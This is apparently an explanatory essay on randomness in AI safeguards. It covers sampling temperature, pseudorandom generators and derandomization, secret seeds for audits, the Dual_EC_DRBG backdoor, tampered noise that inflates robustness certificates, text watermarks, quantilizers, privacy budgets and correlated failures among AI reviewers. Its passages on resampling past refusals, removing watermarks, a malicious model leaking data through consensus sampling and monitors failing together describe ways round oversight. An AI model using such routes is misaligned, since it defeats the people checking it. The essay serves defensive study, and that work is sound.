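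Agreement between samples is weaker evidence that an answer is right than disagreement is that it is wrong. If the model has learned a false year and gives it 90% of the time, five samples will all give that year 59% of the time. Broadwater, reviewing earlier work, reports that consistency and correctness are only weakly related. Models can give correct answers inconsistently, or wrong ones with great confidence.

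A developer could often get the same warning without random draws by looking at the model's probabilities directly. In the example, the most likely year has a probability of only 30%, which is enough to show that the model is uncertain. This is harder for longer answers, because one fact can be worded in many ways, each with a low probability. Comparing the meanings of several samples avoids that problem but requires generating the answer several times.

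### Choosing a temperature

The disagreement test can run separately from the reply the user sees. A system can write its reply at temperature zero, draw five more replies at temperature 1 as a check, and warn the user if they contradict the first. Similarly, Gond and colleagues argue that tests and audits need repeatable answers while creative work benefits from variety. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues against deterministic output in general, but a system can get the benefits of variation and still give a repeatable final answer.

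The case for a low temperature is strongest when tests show that the safe reply is much more probable than the alternatives and people can ask the same question many times. At temperature 1, anyone who gets a refusal can repeat the request to get another random sample, much like someone who resubmits a picture to a randomized image classifier, whereas at temperature zero they have to change the request to get a different reply. Larsen recommends lower temperatures for safety-critical uses for a similar reason.

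The disadvantage of temperature zero is that failures become correlated. Suppose 1,000 people send the same harmful request. If the model complies 1.8% of the time, about 18 of them get a harmful answer. At temperature zero, either none do or, apart from rounding differences, all 1,000 do. A prompt that works for one person then works for everyone they share it with, although the developer can also more easily find the fault and check that a correction works.

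Testing at a higher temperature than users will get can reveal some failures sooner. In the two-reply example, a tester who samples at temperature 1 will see the harmful reply after about 56 tries on average, compared with about 3,000 at temperature 0.5. Squaring the odds of the harmful reply at temperature 1 gives its odds at 0.5. Real replies involve hundreds of token choices, so this calculation won't be exact, but a higher temperature can still make failures appear sooner. The tester also needs to run the model at the temperature users will get, since some failures become more common as the temperature falls, as GPT-OSS's gibberish did.

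## When fixed or pseudorandom bits can replace true randomness

A server that samples a model's tokens from a recorded seed makes no random choices once it has the seed. Many safeguards that look random work the same way, because computers usually get random-looking numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which is a deterministic program. Whether these numbers are good enough depends on what they are used for and who knows the seed.

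### What it means to fool a test

Suppose a generator G turns a seed of s bits into a longer string of n bits. A test f is any procedure that reads n bits and answers 0 or 1. Computer scientists say that G fools f with error ε if

|Pr[f(x) = 1] − Pr[f(G(z)) = 1]| ≤ ε

where x is a string of n truly random bits and z is a random seed.

For example, a generator can take two random bits and add a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The possible outputs are 000, 011, 101 and 110. This generator fools every test that uses only two of the three bits, since each pair behaves like two coin tosses. It doesn't fool a test that checks whether the number of 1s is even, because its output always passes, while three coin tosses pass only half the time.

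No pseudorandom generator passes every test, because one possible test checks whether a string is on the list of the generator's outputs. Designers therefore aim for generators that pass a limited class of tests, such as all programs that run within a certain time or memory.

A randomized algorithm with a fixed input is also a test of this kind, because it reads random bits and gives an answer. If G fools this test, the algorithm can use G's output in place of random bits, and its chance of error rises by at most ε.

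If a designer publishes one fixed seed, anyone can repeat the computation exactly but can also look for an input on which that seed does badly. For example, QuickSort with a published seed is still fast on ordinary lists, but an opponent can build a list that makes it slow.

A secret seed prevents this as long as the opponent can't guess it or work it out from past outputs.

A computer can also avoid choosing a random seed by trying every one. If seeds are 20 bits long, it can run the algorithm with all 1,048,576 of them and take the majority answer. Suppose the algorithm is wrong on at most a third of truly random strings and ε is 0.1. Then it is wrong for at most about 43% of seeds, so the majority is always right. Some problems have a simpler solution. For example, comparing two polynomials of degree 5 at six distinct fixed values always shows whether they are the same.

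### P versus BPP

Trying a few values no longer works when the polynomials have many variables. With 100 variables, none raised to more than the first power, the same approach would use two values for each variable and take 2^100 comparisons. Random testing is still fast. If each variable gets a random whole number from 1 to 20,000, two different polynomials of this kind agree with probability at most 100/20,000, or 0.5%. This follows from the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, cites the lemma as the reason randomness makes this problem easy. Researchers haven't found a deterministic method that is fast for all polynomials.

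P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. BPP is the class that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with at most a one-third chance of error on every input. Taking the majority answer from 101 independent runs reduces that chance to less than 0.1%. Every problem in P is also in BPP, but whether BPP contains any other problems is an open question.

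*The Power of Noise* uses this question to argue against the view that randomness never helps. Steinhardt argues that if more thought could always replace a random draw, P = BPP should be easy to prove. Some readers objected that the comparison is unfair because it lets only the randomized algorithm fail occasionally. Steinhardt answers that a deterministic algorithm is either right or wrong on each input, and nobody would accept an addition program that was correct except that it returned 3 for 1 + 1.

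Most researchers nevertheless expect P and BPP to be equal, mainly because Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997 that P = BPP if there is a function that a computer can calculate in exponential time but no circuit of less than exponential size can compute. From such a function, one can construct another whose values small circuits can guess barely better than chance. A generator then applies this second function to many overlapping pieces of a short seed. If a fast test could tell the results from coin tosses, one could turn the test into a small circuit that predicted the function, which is impossible by assumption.

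Steinhardt also expects a proof to come from better pseudorandom numbers, not from careful reasoning about which inputs are likely. Such a proof would only partly support Jaynes, because each problem would have a deterministic method, but that method might work by imitating the random one.

Researchers have also removed randomness from many specific problems. In June 2026, five researchers found a very fast deterministic method, run on many processors at once, for pairing the members of two groups so that everyone has an acceptable partner. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, describes finding such a method as a central problem that had been open since the 1980s.

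P versus BPP was still open in early December 2026. A proof that the two classes differ would also show that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. This follows because Clemens Lautemann's proof, explained in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), places BPP in a class that would shrink to P if P equalled NP. On December 3, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics and told readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

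### Programs with very little memory

The corresponding question for programs with very little memory now has an answer. L is the class of problems that a deterministic program can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a billion bits, the logarithm is about 30, so the program can store a few positions in the input but can't copy much of it. BPL is the class that randomized programs can solve with the same amount of memory, in polynomial time and with a limited chance of error. Hoza's *Recent Progress on Derandomizing Space-Bounded Computation* explains that L = BPL means removing randomness never increases the memory by more than a constant factor.

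Randomness seemed useful here because it allows a search with very little memory. Suppose a walker wants to know whether the exit of a maze with 1,000 junctions and 1,500 corridors is reachable, and takes a random corridor at every junction. If the exit is reachable, the walker finds it in at most about 3 million steps on average, and the chance of not finding it within 60 million steps is less than one in 1,000. A walker who hasn't found the exit by then can therefore conclude, with that small chance of error, that it is unreachable. The walker has to remember only the current junction and the number of steps so far.

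Cheng, Huang and Wu (2026), in *Simulating Space Bounded Read-k PTMs with Space Bounded Read-Once PTMs*, date this randomized method to 1979 and a low-memory deterministic one to 2005. For BPL as a whole, Noam Nisan built a generator in the early 1990s that fools every program with this little memory. Its seed length is proportional to (log n)², so trying every seed takes about that much memory. Later methods reduced this to slightly less than (log n)^1.5. If log n is 30, and ignoring constant factors, they reduced the memory needed from 900 bits to 164 or slightly less, while L = BPL requires 30.

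In 2026 an OpenAI model proved that L = BPL, which Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called "one of the great derandomization conjectures short of P=BPP". OpenAI published the proof on October 6 and also released a version for the proof checker Lean. Fortnow (2026) notes in *OpenAI Math Collection* that the company had not released the model.

The proof described in *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) treats each possible state of the program as a point on a map, with arrows to the states that can follow. It estimates the chance of getting from the starting point to the answer "yes" by repeatedly adding shortcuts and splitting busy points into copies. Each stage greatly reduces the largest numbers in the calculation while at most doubling the number of points in use. The method needs only on the order of log n random bits, which is few enough to try every combination of them. Earlier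 methods needed more memory because they stored several layers of seeds.

The theorem covers programs that draw a new random bit whenever they need one and can reuse earlier bits only by storing them in memory. Cheng and colleagues extend it to programs that can return to each random bit a fixed number of times. Neither result covers programs that can reread their random bits without limit. The constant factor is also probably far too large for practical use, since Xie reports that the proof chooses eight "sufficiently large" constants in turn, each depending on earlier ones.

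### Hiding a move needs a secret

These theorems are about questions with a right answer, such as whether the exit is reachable, where nobody gains by predicting a correct program's output. In the example with one guard and two targets, a deterministic program can calculate that the guard should be at the first target 75% of the time. But if a deterministic program with no secret input also chose today's position, the attacker could run the same program to find out where the guard will be. This would be true even if P equalled BPP. The theorems also don't remove the need for noise in private data analysis.

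A generator with a secret seed can protect the guard. If the generator fools every program that the attacker could run, with error ε, then using its bits in place of coin tosses can raise the attacker's average by at most 3ε, from 0.75 to 0.75 + 3ε, because an attack is worth between 0 and 3. If the average rose by more, the attack would be a test that the generator failed to fool.

This takes a stronger generator than the one used in the argument for P = BPP. That generator is allowed to run longer than the tests it fools, while the guard's generator has to fool attackers who may have much more computing power than the defender. Generators this strong can exist only if P differs from NP, so their security rests on an unproven assumption that most of modern cryptography also relies on.

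The seed must also be hard to guess. At a trillion guesses a second, trying every 128-bit seed would take about 10^19 years. But if the defender uses the time of day in seconds as the seed, there are only 86,400 possibilities. An attacker who has recorded the guard's position for 30 days can try them all, and will usually find that only one matches the record.

Many common pseudorandom generators were not designed for uses that require secrecy. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, explain that most popular ones are based on the linear congruential method, which multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after division by a third. For example, if the rule is "multiply by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16", starting from 7 gives 6, then 1, then 8. Anyone who knows the rule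 and sees the 6 can predict the rest. Real generators use much larger numbers and scramble them, but a defender who needs secrecy should use one designed for cryptography.

### Private information instead of a draw

A reader of *The Power of Noise* commented that a mixed strategy doesn't have to be truly random and "only needs to be unpredictable by the opponent". The economist John Harsanyi had formalized this idea in a theorem in 1973.

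Suppose the guard has a bad knee, and standing at the first target adds between 0 and 0.1 to the defender's loss, depending on how the knee feels that day. The attacker gets an extra benefit between 0 and 0.1 from attacking the first target. The two amounts are independent and uniformly distributed, and each side knows only its own.

Neither side tosses a coin. The guard goes to the first target if the knee's cost that day is below some cutoff, and the attacker goes there if the benefit is above another cutoff. Let p be the probability that the guard is at the first target and q the probability that the attacker chooses it. The guard's cutoff is then 0.1p and the attacker's is 0.1(1 − q). At the cutoff, each side must find its two options equally good:

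1 − q + 0.1p = 3q

3(1 − p) + 0.1(1 − q) = p

The solution is p = 76.8% and q = 26.9%. If the private amounts range only up to 0.01, the solution is p = 75.2% and q = 25.2%. As the amounts shrink towards zero, p and q approach the 75% and 25% of the original mixed strategies.

Harsanyi proved that this works for the mixed equilibria of almost every finite game. Each player follows a deterministic rule, but the others can't predict the result because they don't know the rule's input. The rule also solves the problem of motivation, since on nearly every day the guard strictly prefers the position it gives.

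Private information, such as whether the defender's knee hurts, can replace random bits only if the attacker can't infer it. If the knee hurts when it rains, the attacker can check the weather. If a bad day usually follows another bad day, yesterday's position reveals something about today's. A secret seed is easier to protect, and it lets the defender set the probabilities exactly.

### When the bits are bad

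A generator can also produce numbers that look random but have the wrong distribution. Dahiya and colleagues attacked randomized smoothing with such a generator. The radius in a smoothing certificate is valid only if the noise follows a bell curve, so someone who tampers with the generator can make a fragile answer look robust.

Suppose a classifier labels a picture "cat" whenever one pixel is brighter than a cutoff, and in one picture that pixel is only 0.025 above it. With σ = 0.25, untampered noise gives "cat" in 54% of noisy copies, which corresponds to a radius of 0.025. If the tampered noise is always positive, it never pushes the pixel below the cutoff, so every copy is labeled "cat". With 10,000 copies, the certified radius is then 0.80, which is 32 times too large.

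The attack changed the default generator in NumPy, a widely used mathematics library. The generator produces 64 bits at a time, and NumPy uses one of them to set the sign when it turns them into bell-curve noise. The strongest version of the attack fixed that bit so that the noise was always positive. In a test on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, the certified radius more than doubled for 18% of those that kept the same label, and in the worst case it was 81 times too large. Dahiya and colleagues cite an earlier finding that attackers succeed 53% of the time when they can change a picture by twice the true radius.

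According to the paper, the attacks passed the standard tests for random bits from NIST, the US standards agency. Those tests look for patterns in the raw bits, while the certificate depends on the noise that the software makes from them. The strongest attack, which used always-positive noise directly, reduced the number of correct labels from 374 to 314 out of 500, a drop that a careful user might notice.

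Honest mistakes can have similar effects. Dahiya and colleagues describe a 2012 discovery that rounding in the textbook method of generating noise for differential privacy made the distributions slightly wrong, which broke the privacy guarantee.

The best-known case of a suspect generator is Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST included in a standard for cryptography. It keeps a secret state s and uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve with a rule for adding its points together. At each step it outputs most of sQ and calculates its next state from sP. Now suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then

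d × sQ = sP

so they can calculate the next state from a single output, after trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing bits. They can then predict everything that follows. To everyone else the output looks nearly random, and finding d from P and Q alone is infeasible.

Dahiya and colleagues report that the US National Security Agency pushed to include the generator in the standard, and that researchers had raised concerns by 2005. The security company RSA still made it the default in a software library. After documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 described a secret programme to weaken encryption standards, NIST (2013) strongly recommended that people stop using the generator. NIST then dropped it from a draft of the standard but kept the other three generators. The final version, NIST (2015), also left it out.

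### Draws that outsiders can check

A secret seed protects an audit from the company under audit, but outsiders then have to trust the auditor. Publishing the seed afterwards lets them repeat the draw, but doesn't prove that the draw was fair. In the earlier example of 400 model updates, 20 of them untested, about 12% of seeds give a sample of 40 with no skipped tests. A dishonest auditor could try seeds until one gave a clean sample and then publish only that one. This would take about nine attempts on average.

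A commit-and-reveal scheme prevents this:

1. The company publishes the list of updates and a hash of each test record. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same code.
2. The auditor and the company each choose a long random number in secret and publish its hash.
3. Both reveal their numbers, and anyone can check them against the hashes.
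4. A public program combines the numbers into a seed and uses it to draw the sample.

Suppose the company and the auditor each choose a digit, and the seed is the last digit of the sum. If either side chooses at random, every seed is equally likely whatever the other chose, so the draw is fair if at least one side is honest. Without the hashes, whoever revealed second could choose a number to produce the seed they wanted. The real numbers have to be long because anyone could work out a single digit from its hash by hashing all ten digits.

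The side that reveals second still has one way to cheat. It learns the result first and can refuse to reveal its number, perhaps blaming a technical fault. If each refusal led to a new draw, a company with 20 skipped tests could raise its chance of a clean sample from 12% to about 46% in five draws. The rules should therefore count a refusal as a failed audit.

The seed can also come from a public source that neither side controls, such as next Saturday's lottery numbers. NIST has run a public beacon that publishes 512 random bits every minute. The auditor has to name the source and the exact rule in advance, and the company has to publish its list before the numbers appear. Otherwise either side could adjust its choices to suit the result. People also have to trust whoever runs the source, though combining several independent sources reduces their reliance on any one operator.

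### Watermarks in text

Some developers mark their models' text so that they can recognize it later. One way to do this is to replace the random numbers that choose each token with pseudorandom ones calculated from a secret key and the last few tokens. Aaronson designed the following rule while working at OpenAI. The key gives every possible next token i a number r_i between 0 and 1. If p_i is the model's probability for that token, the system chooses the token with the largest value of

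r_i^(1/p_i)

If the r_i were truly random, this would choose each token with exactly its usual probability. So a single marked answer looks like ordinary output to a reader without the key, provided that the generator is good and the text doesn't repeat the same few tokens.

Someone with the key can recalculate the number for each token in a text. In text unrelated to the key, these numbers average 0.5. In marked text, the number for a token that had probability p averages 1/(1 + p), because the rule favours tokens with high numbers. Over 200 choices between two equally likely tokens, the average in marked text should be about 0.67. Unmarked text of that length has less than a one-in-a-million chance of averaging above 0.6.

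When p is 1, the formula gives 0.5, the same as for unmarked text. The mark therefore needs text in which more than one next token was possible. If only 20 of the 200 tokens involve an even choice between two tokens and the other 180 are certain, the average is only 0.517, which is too close to 0.5 to show that the text is marked. A short factual answer, an exact quotation or any text generated at temperature zero can't carry a reliable mark of this kind.

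The key has to stay secret because anyone who has it can write text that carries the mark, or change tokens until the mark disappears. Heavy paraphrasing can remove the mark even without the key. Unless the system adds something that varies, the same prompt always gets the same numbers and therefore the same answer.

### Which replacement is enough

The table assumes that the generator works properly and that any secret seed is long enough.

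| Mechanism | What its randomness does | What is enough | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm for a question with a right answer | Saves time or memory | No seed for small-memory programs; for polynomial-time programs in general, no seed if P = BPP | Predicting a correct answer gives an opponent no advantage |
| Smoothing certificate | Estimates how often noisy copies get each label | A published seed drawn after the picture is fixed; no seed for some kinds of noise | Someone who knew the seed first could look for a picture that gets a false certificate |
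| Guard or patrol schedule | Hides a position | A secret seed | An attacker can run any program that has no secret input |
| Audit sample | Hides which cases the auditor will check | A seed that stays secret until the records are fixed, then becomes public | The company can't adapt to the draw, and outsiders can repeat it |
| Quantilizer | Limits the chance of any one action | A secret seed | An adversary who knew the seed could make the chosen action the harmful one |
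| Differential privacy | Hides one person's data | A secret seed, but only against observers with limited computing power | With a known seed, the output depends only on the data |
| Text watermark | Chooses tokens and leaves a trace | A secret key | Anyone with the key can forge or remove the mark |

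## How randomized safeguards combine

Suppose two auditors each check 100 of a company's 1,000 invoices, and each list looks random to the company. If each auditor uses a separate secret seed, they both miss a given invoice with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so together they cover 19% of invoices on average. If both run the same software with the same seed, they pick the same 100 invoices and cover 10%. If they draw one random list of 200 invoices and check half each, they cover 20%.

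| How they draw | Checked at least once | Checked twice | If one list leaks, chance of a check on the other invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same seed | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Separate seeds | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| One draw, split in two | 20% | 0% | 11% |

Two auditors who leave the same program on its standard settings may share a seed without knowing it, so their draws aren't independent by default. Independent draws also aren't always best. Splitting one draw between the auditors covers more invoices, and sharing a draw is better when each selected invoice needs a second opinion. But splitting requires the auditors to cooperate, and anyone who steals their joint seed learns both lists.

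Coordination matters more as the number of auditors grows. Ten auditors who each check 10% can cover everything if they split the work, but only 65% on average if they draw independently. *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games* (Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues) studies this problem for agencies such as the US Coast Guard and local police, which schedule their patrols of the same port separately. It proves that when all targets are equally valuable, coordination raises the coverage of the least protected target by a factor of at most 1.58. Suppose the agencies' separate chances of covering a target add up to C, where C is at most 1. If their patrols never overlap, they cover the target with probability C. If they draw independently with the same chances, they cover it with probability at least 1 − e^(−C), which is at least 63% of C.

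The limit disappears when targets differ in value. Suppose one guard can reach the left and middle targets, the other can reach the middle and right ones, and the middle target is so valuable that somebody must always be there. If both guards see the same coin toss, it can decide which of them takes the middle while the other covers an end, so each end has a guard half the time. Without a shared signal, one guard has to stay in the middle permanently, and the end only that guard can reach is never covered.

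Separate planning can do even more damage. In another of their examples, each of two agencies can protect either all ten of its own targets or any one of the other agency's. Together they could protect all 20 targets all the time, by each covering its own. But an agency that plans as if it were alone picks each of its 11 options equally often, and if both do so, each target is protected at most 18% of the time.

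### Many small choices

Bounds on probability ratios multiply when an agent makes several choices in a row. A quantilizer makes no single action more than 1/q times as likely as its trusted source does. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. With q = 0.01, every step can add a factor of 100, so for T steps

Q(a1, …, aT) ≤ 100^T × D(a1, …, aT)

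This bound is 1 million for three steps and 10^20 for ten.

Suppose a human office assistant asks for access to one more folder in 1% of tasks, independently each time. The proxy ranks this action first because extra access makes later work faster. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses separately for each task will ask every time, so after ten tasks it has access to ten new folders. A human would occasionally make any one of these requests, but would make all ten in a row with probability 10^-20. If the danger comes from having access to all ten folders at once, the bound for a single step gives almost no protection.

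Suppose the quantilizer instead chooses a plan for all ten tasks at once, from the top 1% of human ten-task sequences, and the proxy ranks the sequences by their number of requests. Humans make two or more requests in 0.43% of sequences and exactly one in 9.1%. The quantilizer therefore makes one request in 57% of runs and two or more in 43%. It makes all ten with probability 10^-18, which is 100 times the human rate. This approach requires sampling complete plans, which is rarely practical for long tasks.

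A designer could instead divide the limit of 100 among the steps. With ten steps, each can have a factor of 100^(1/10), or 1.58, so q is 0.63. With 100 steps, q is 0.955, so the agent does little more than copy its source.

The factors don't accumulate like this if the choices are unrelated. When an agent answers 1,000 questions from different people, and the harm from each answer doesn't depend on the others, the total harm is the sum of the harms from each answer. Each of these is at most 100 times the source's, so the total is at most 100 times the source's total.

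Some tasks fall between these cases because earlier choices affect later ones, but the harm at any moment depends only on the agent's current state, such as the number of folders it can open. For these tasks, a designer can limit the share of time the agent spends in each state to a fixed multiple of the trusted source's share. The total harm is then at most the same multiple of the trusted source's, however many steps there are. A human assistant almost never has ten extra folders after ten tasks, so that state stays extremely rare even if the agent can be in it 100 times as often.

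The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proved in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) that a computer can find the best policy of this kind exactly in polynomial time if each step counts for less than the one before by a fixed ratio. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, this one may have to choose at random. The method needs a complete list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, which nobody has for an agent on the open internet. Each state must also record everything that affects the harm, so recording only how many folders the agent has opened isn't enough if the order matters too.

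### Privacy over many questions

The same multiplication limits how many questions a private database can answer. If one person's record can change the probability of each result by a factor of at most e^ε, it can change the probability of k results together by a factor of at most e^(kε). The values of ε therefore add up, which is the basic composition theorem of differential privacy. For 100 counts at ε = 0.1 each, the total is 10, which is very weak protection because it allows a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

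Dwork and Roth's textbook also gives an advanced composition theorem, which allows the promise to fail with a small probability δ. The total is then

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With 100 uses, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the first term is 4.80 and the second is 1.05, so the total is about 5.9. The factor falls from 22,000 to about 350.

The improvement comes from evidence that partly cancels across answers. Suppose an observer wants to know whether Mr. X is ill. Because of the noise, some answers suggest that he is ill and others that he is healthy. The observer's evidence therefore grows like a random walk, roughly with the square root of the number of answers, plus a slow drift towards the truth. With these values of ε and δ, the basic theorem gives the smaller total for up to 28 questions and the advanced one from 29 onward.

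A quantilizer gets no such benefit from cancellation, because every action it can take is exactly 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, except an action that falls across the cutoff.

Both theorems hold even if the observer chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, but they require fresh, independent noise for every question. Suppose a hospital adds the same random number to the count of all patients with a disease and to the count of all such patients except Mr. X. Subtracting one answer from the other removes the noise and reveals whether Mr. X has the disease. Sharing a random draw is therefore more harmful here than in the audit, where two auditors with the same seed still cover 10% of cases.

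To keep the total ε fixed, a designer has to add more noise to each answer. Canonne and colleagues describe the standard method, in which the noise in each of d counts grows in proportion to d. For 100 counts and a total ε of 1, the average error in each count is about 100.

### Asking the same question again

Noise drawn anew for each answer also averages out. With ε = 0.1, the noise in a count is typically about 14. Someone who asks for the same count 10,000 times and averages the answers reduces the error to about 0.14, and can then round to the true number. The theorems account for this because each repetition increases the total ε, which reaches 1,000 under the basic theorem.

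A system that stores its first answer and repeats it reveals nothing more, so ε stays at 0.1 however often people ask. The disadvantage is that asking again can't correct an unlucky first answer, such as a count that is wrong by 40.

Storing answers doesn't stop someone who rewords the question. They can ask how many men and how many women have the disease and add the two, or ask how many patients don't have it and subtract that from the total. The system treats these as new questions and adds new noise to each answer. If it can't recognize every equivalent question, it has to count each one against a fixed budget and stop answering when the budget runs out.

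Risk also accumulates across requests with consensus sampling. For each request, it limits the chance of an unsafe answer to R times the average risk of the safest s models. If that average risk is one in a million and R is 10, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 10,000 requests can be as high as 10%. Leaks add up too. When R is 3, each answer can leak up to 2 bits, so a malicious model could leak a 20-digit card number in 34 answers.

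A user who repeats the request after every abstention also weakens the guarantee. Ten attempts with R = 3 are equivalent to one attempt with R = 30, so the risk bound becomes ten times as large. Storing the first result for each request, including an abstention, prevents this but doesn't stop a user who rewords the request.

Kalai and colleagues leave open how to extend their method to several connected interactions. One difficulty is that the bound depends on how risky the safe models are for a given request, and in a conversation each reply becomes part of the next request. A malicious model can't make the system say anything very unlikely, but it can influence which of several harmless replies the system gives, and one of them may lead to a topic on which the safe models do badly.

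### Reviewers that fail together

A designer can make the random draws described so far independent, but can't ensure the same for the errors of people and AI models, which don't come from a random number generator. Suppose two reviewers read every report, and each misses half of the violations. Together they find 75% of the violations if their misses are independent, but only 50% if they miss the same violations, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing.

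Separate random draws don't solve this. Suppose a model misses 90% of violations of an unfamiliar kind and 1% of all others, and one violation in ten is unfamiliar. It misses 9.9% overall. If ten copies failed independently at that rate, all ten would miss a violation about once in 10 billion cases. But even if each copy makes its own draws at temperature 1, all ten miss an unfamiliar violation with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, so they all miss about 3.5% of violations overall.

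Software engineers met this problem long before language models, in *N-version programming*, where several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on the output. This protects against one team's mistake only if the versions fail on different inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 and found that versions failed together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. Programmers with similar training had misunderstood the same difficult points. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that the problem is worse when one AI model writes the software and copies of that model defend and test it, because they all come from the same distribution and so are more alike than programmers with similar training.

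For two reviewers, an exact formula gives the cost. Let p1 and p2 be their error rates and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that both accept a false claim as

p1·p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

With error rates of 10% and 5%, this gives:

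| Correlation | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% |
| 0.69 (the largest possible) | 5% |

The two middle values are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured on 15 open models, using simple classifiers that judged whether claims were true from the models' internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Despite the lower correlation, choosing a reviewer from another family barely changed the rate of joint errors. With one type of classifier, joint errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and with another they rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between models mattered more. If two reviewers have error rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.36, lowering the correlation to 0.26 cuts their joint errors from 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving both error rates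 instead cuts them to 2.0%.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models label both claims true, they share an error. The check misses the error when both models label the true claim false and the false claim true, because those answers are consistent.

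### How much a panel of models adds

Panels of models show how much correlation reduces the value of extra votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine leading models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answers of 100 people supplied the standard. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

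9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. The panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with the 0.04 items expected from multiplying their error rates. Changing the prompt or the temperature made little difference to the number of effective votes, so more random sampling didn't make the judges independent.

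A majority vote can even be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern more widely. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong options at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

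*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Combining models can still help. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised the average share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have given. That percentage was below 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

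### Ten layers of protection

Many AI developers rely on defence in depth, which means using several safeguards in the hope that at least one will work. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate its appeal with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

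Real safeguards are probably somewhere in between, but we can't work out where from the correlation between each pair alone. The middle three rows below all have ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, with a correlation of about 0.26 between every pair, the value Gorbett and colleagues found for models from different families.

| How the safeguards fail | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|
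| Independently | 1 in 10 billion |
| In a quarter of cases, exactly four fail, chosen at random | 0 |
| Cases vary smoothly in difficulty (a beta distribution) | About 1 in 850 |
| A single cause disables all ten in 2.8% of cases, and other failures are independent | About 1 in 36 |
| Always together | 1 in 10 |

The second row is artificial, but it shows that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the safeguards fail together. The other two rows are more plausible, and both give a risk more than 10 million times the independent estimate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) also found a gap in data from 67 models. On open-ended mathematics and programming questions, every model got the same question wrong 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as pairwise correlations predicted. Developers therefore need to measure how often all their safeguards fail on the same case.

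Nobody has measured the correlation between whole approaches to alignment, so 0.26 is only an illustration. Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven possible causes of failure, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or developers' unwillingness to accept the cost of safety. They tentatively conclude that many of the techniques share causes of failure, though some differ enough to combine well.

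If a single cause disables every safeguard in 2.8% of cases, adding an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness leaves the risk at 2.8%. Adding a safeguard that fails half the time, but independently of that cause, cuts the risk to 1.4%, even though it is much less reliable on its own. Human review of a random 10% of cases is also independent, provided that the cause doesn't affect which cases are selected or mislead the reviewers. But it can catch only a tenth of the failures, so it reduces the risk to about 2.5%.

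### What has a proof

Adding up the safeguards' failure probabilities always gives a valid upper limit on the chance that at least one fails. Multiplying them to get the chance that all fail is valid only if the failures are independent, or if each probability is calculated given that the earlier safeguards have failed. If neither condition is known to hold, the only guarantee is that the chance of all the safeguards failing is no higher than the most reliable one's chance of failing.

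A designer can make random draws independent by using separate secret seeds. Reviewers' independence depends on how they judge difficult cases, and most of the measurements above show that their judgements are not independent.

| Combination | What has a proof | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Two random audits of 10% | 19% coverage on average | Separate draws that the company can't predict |
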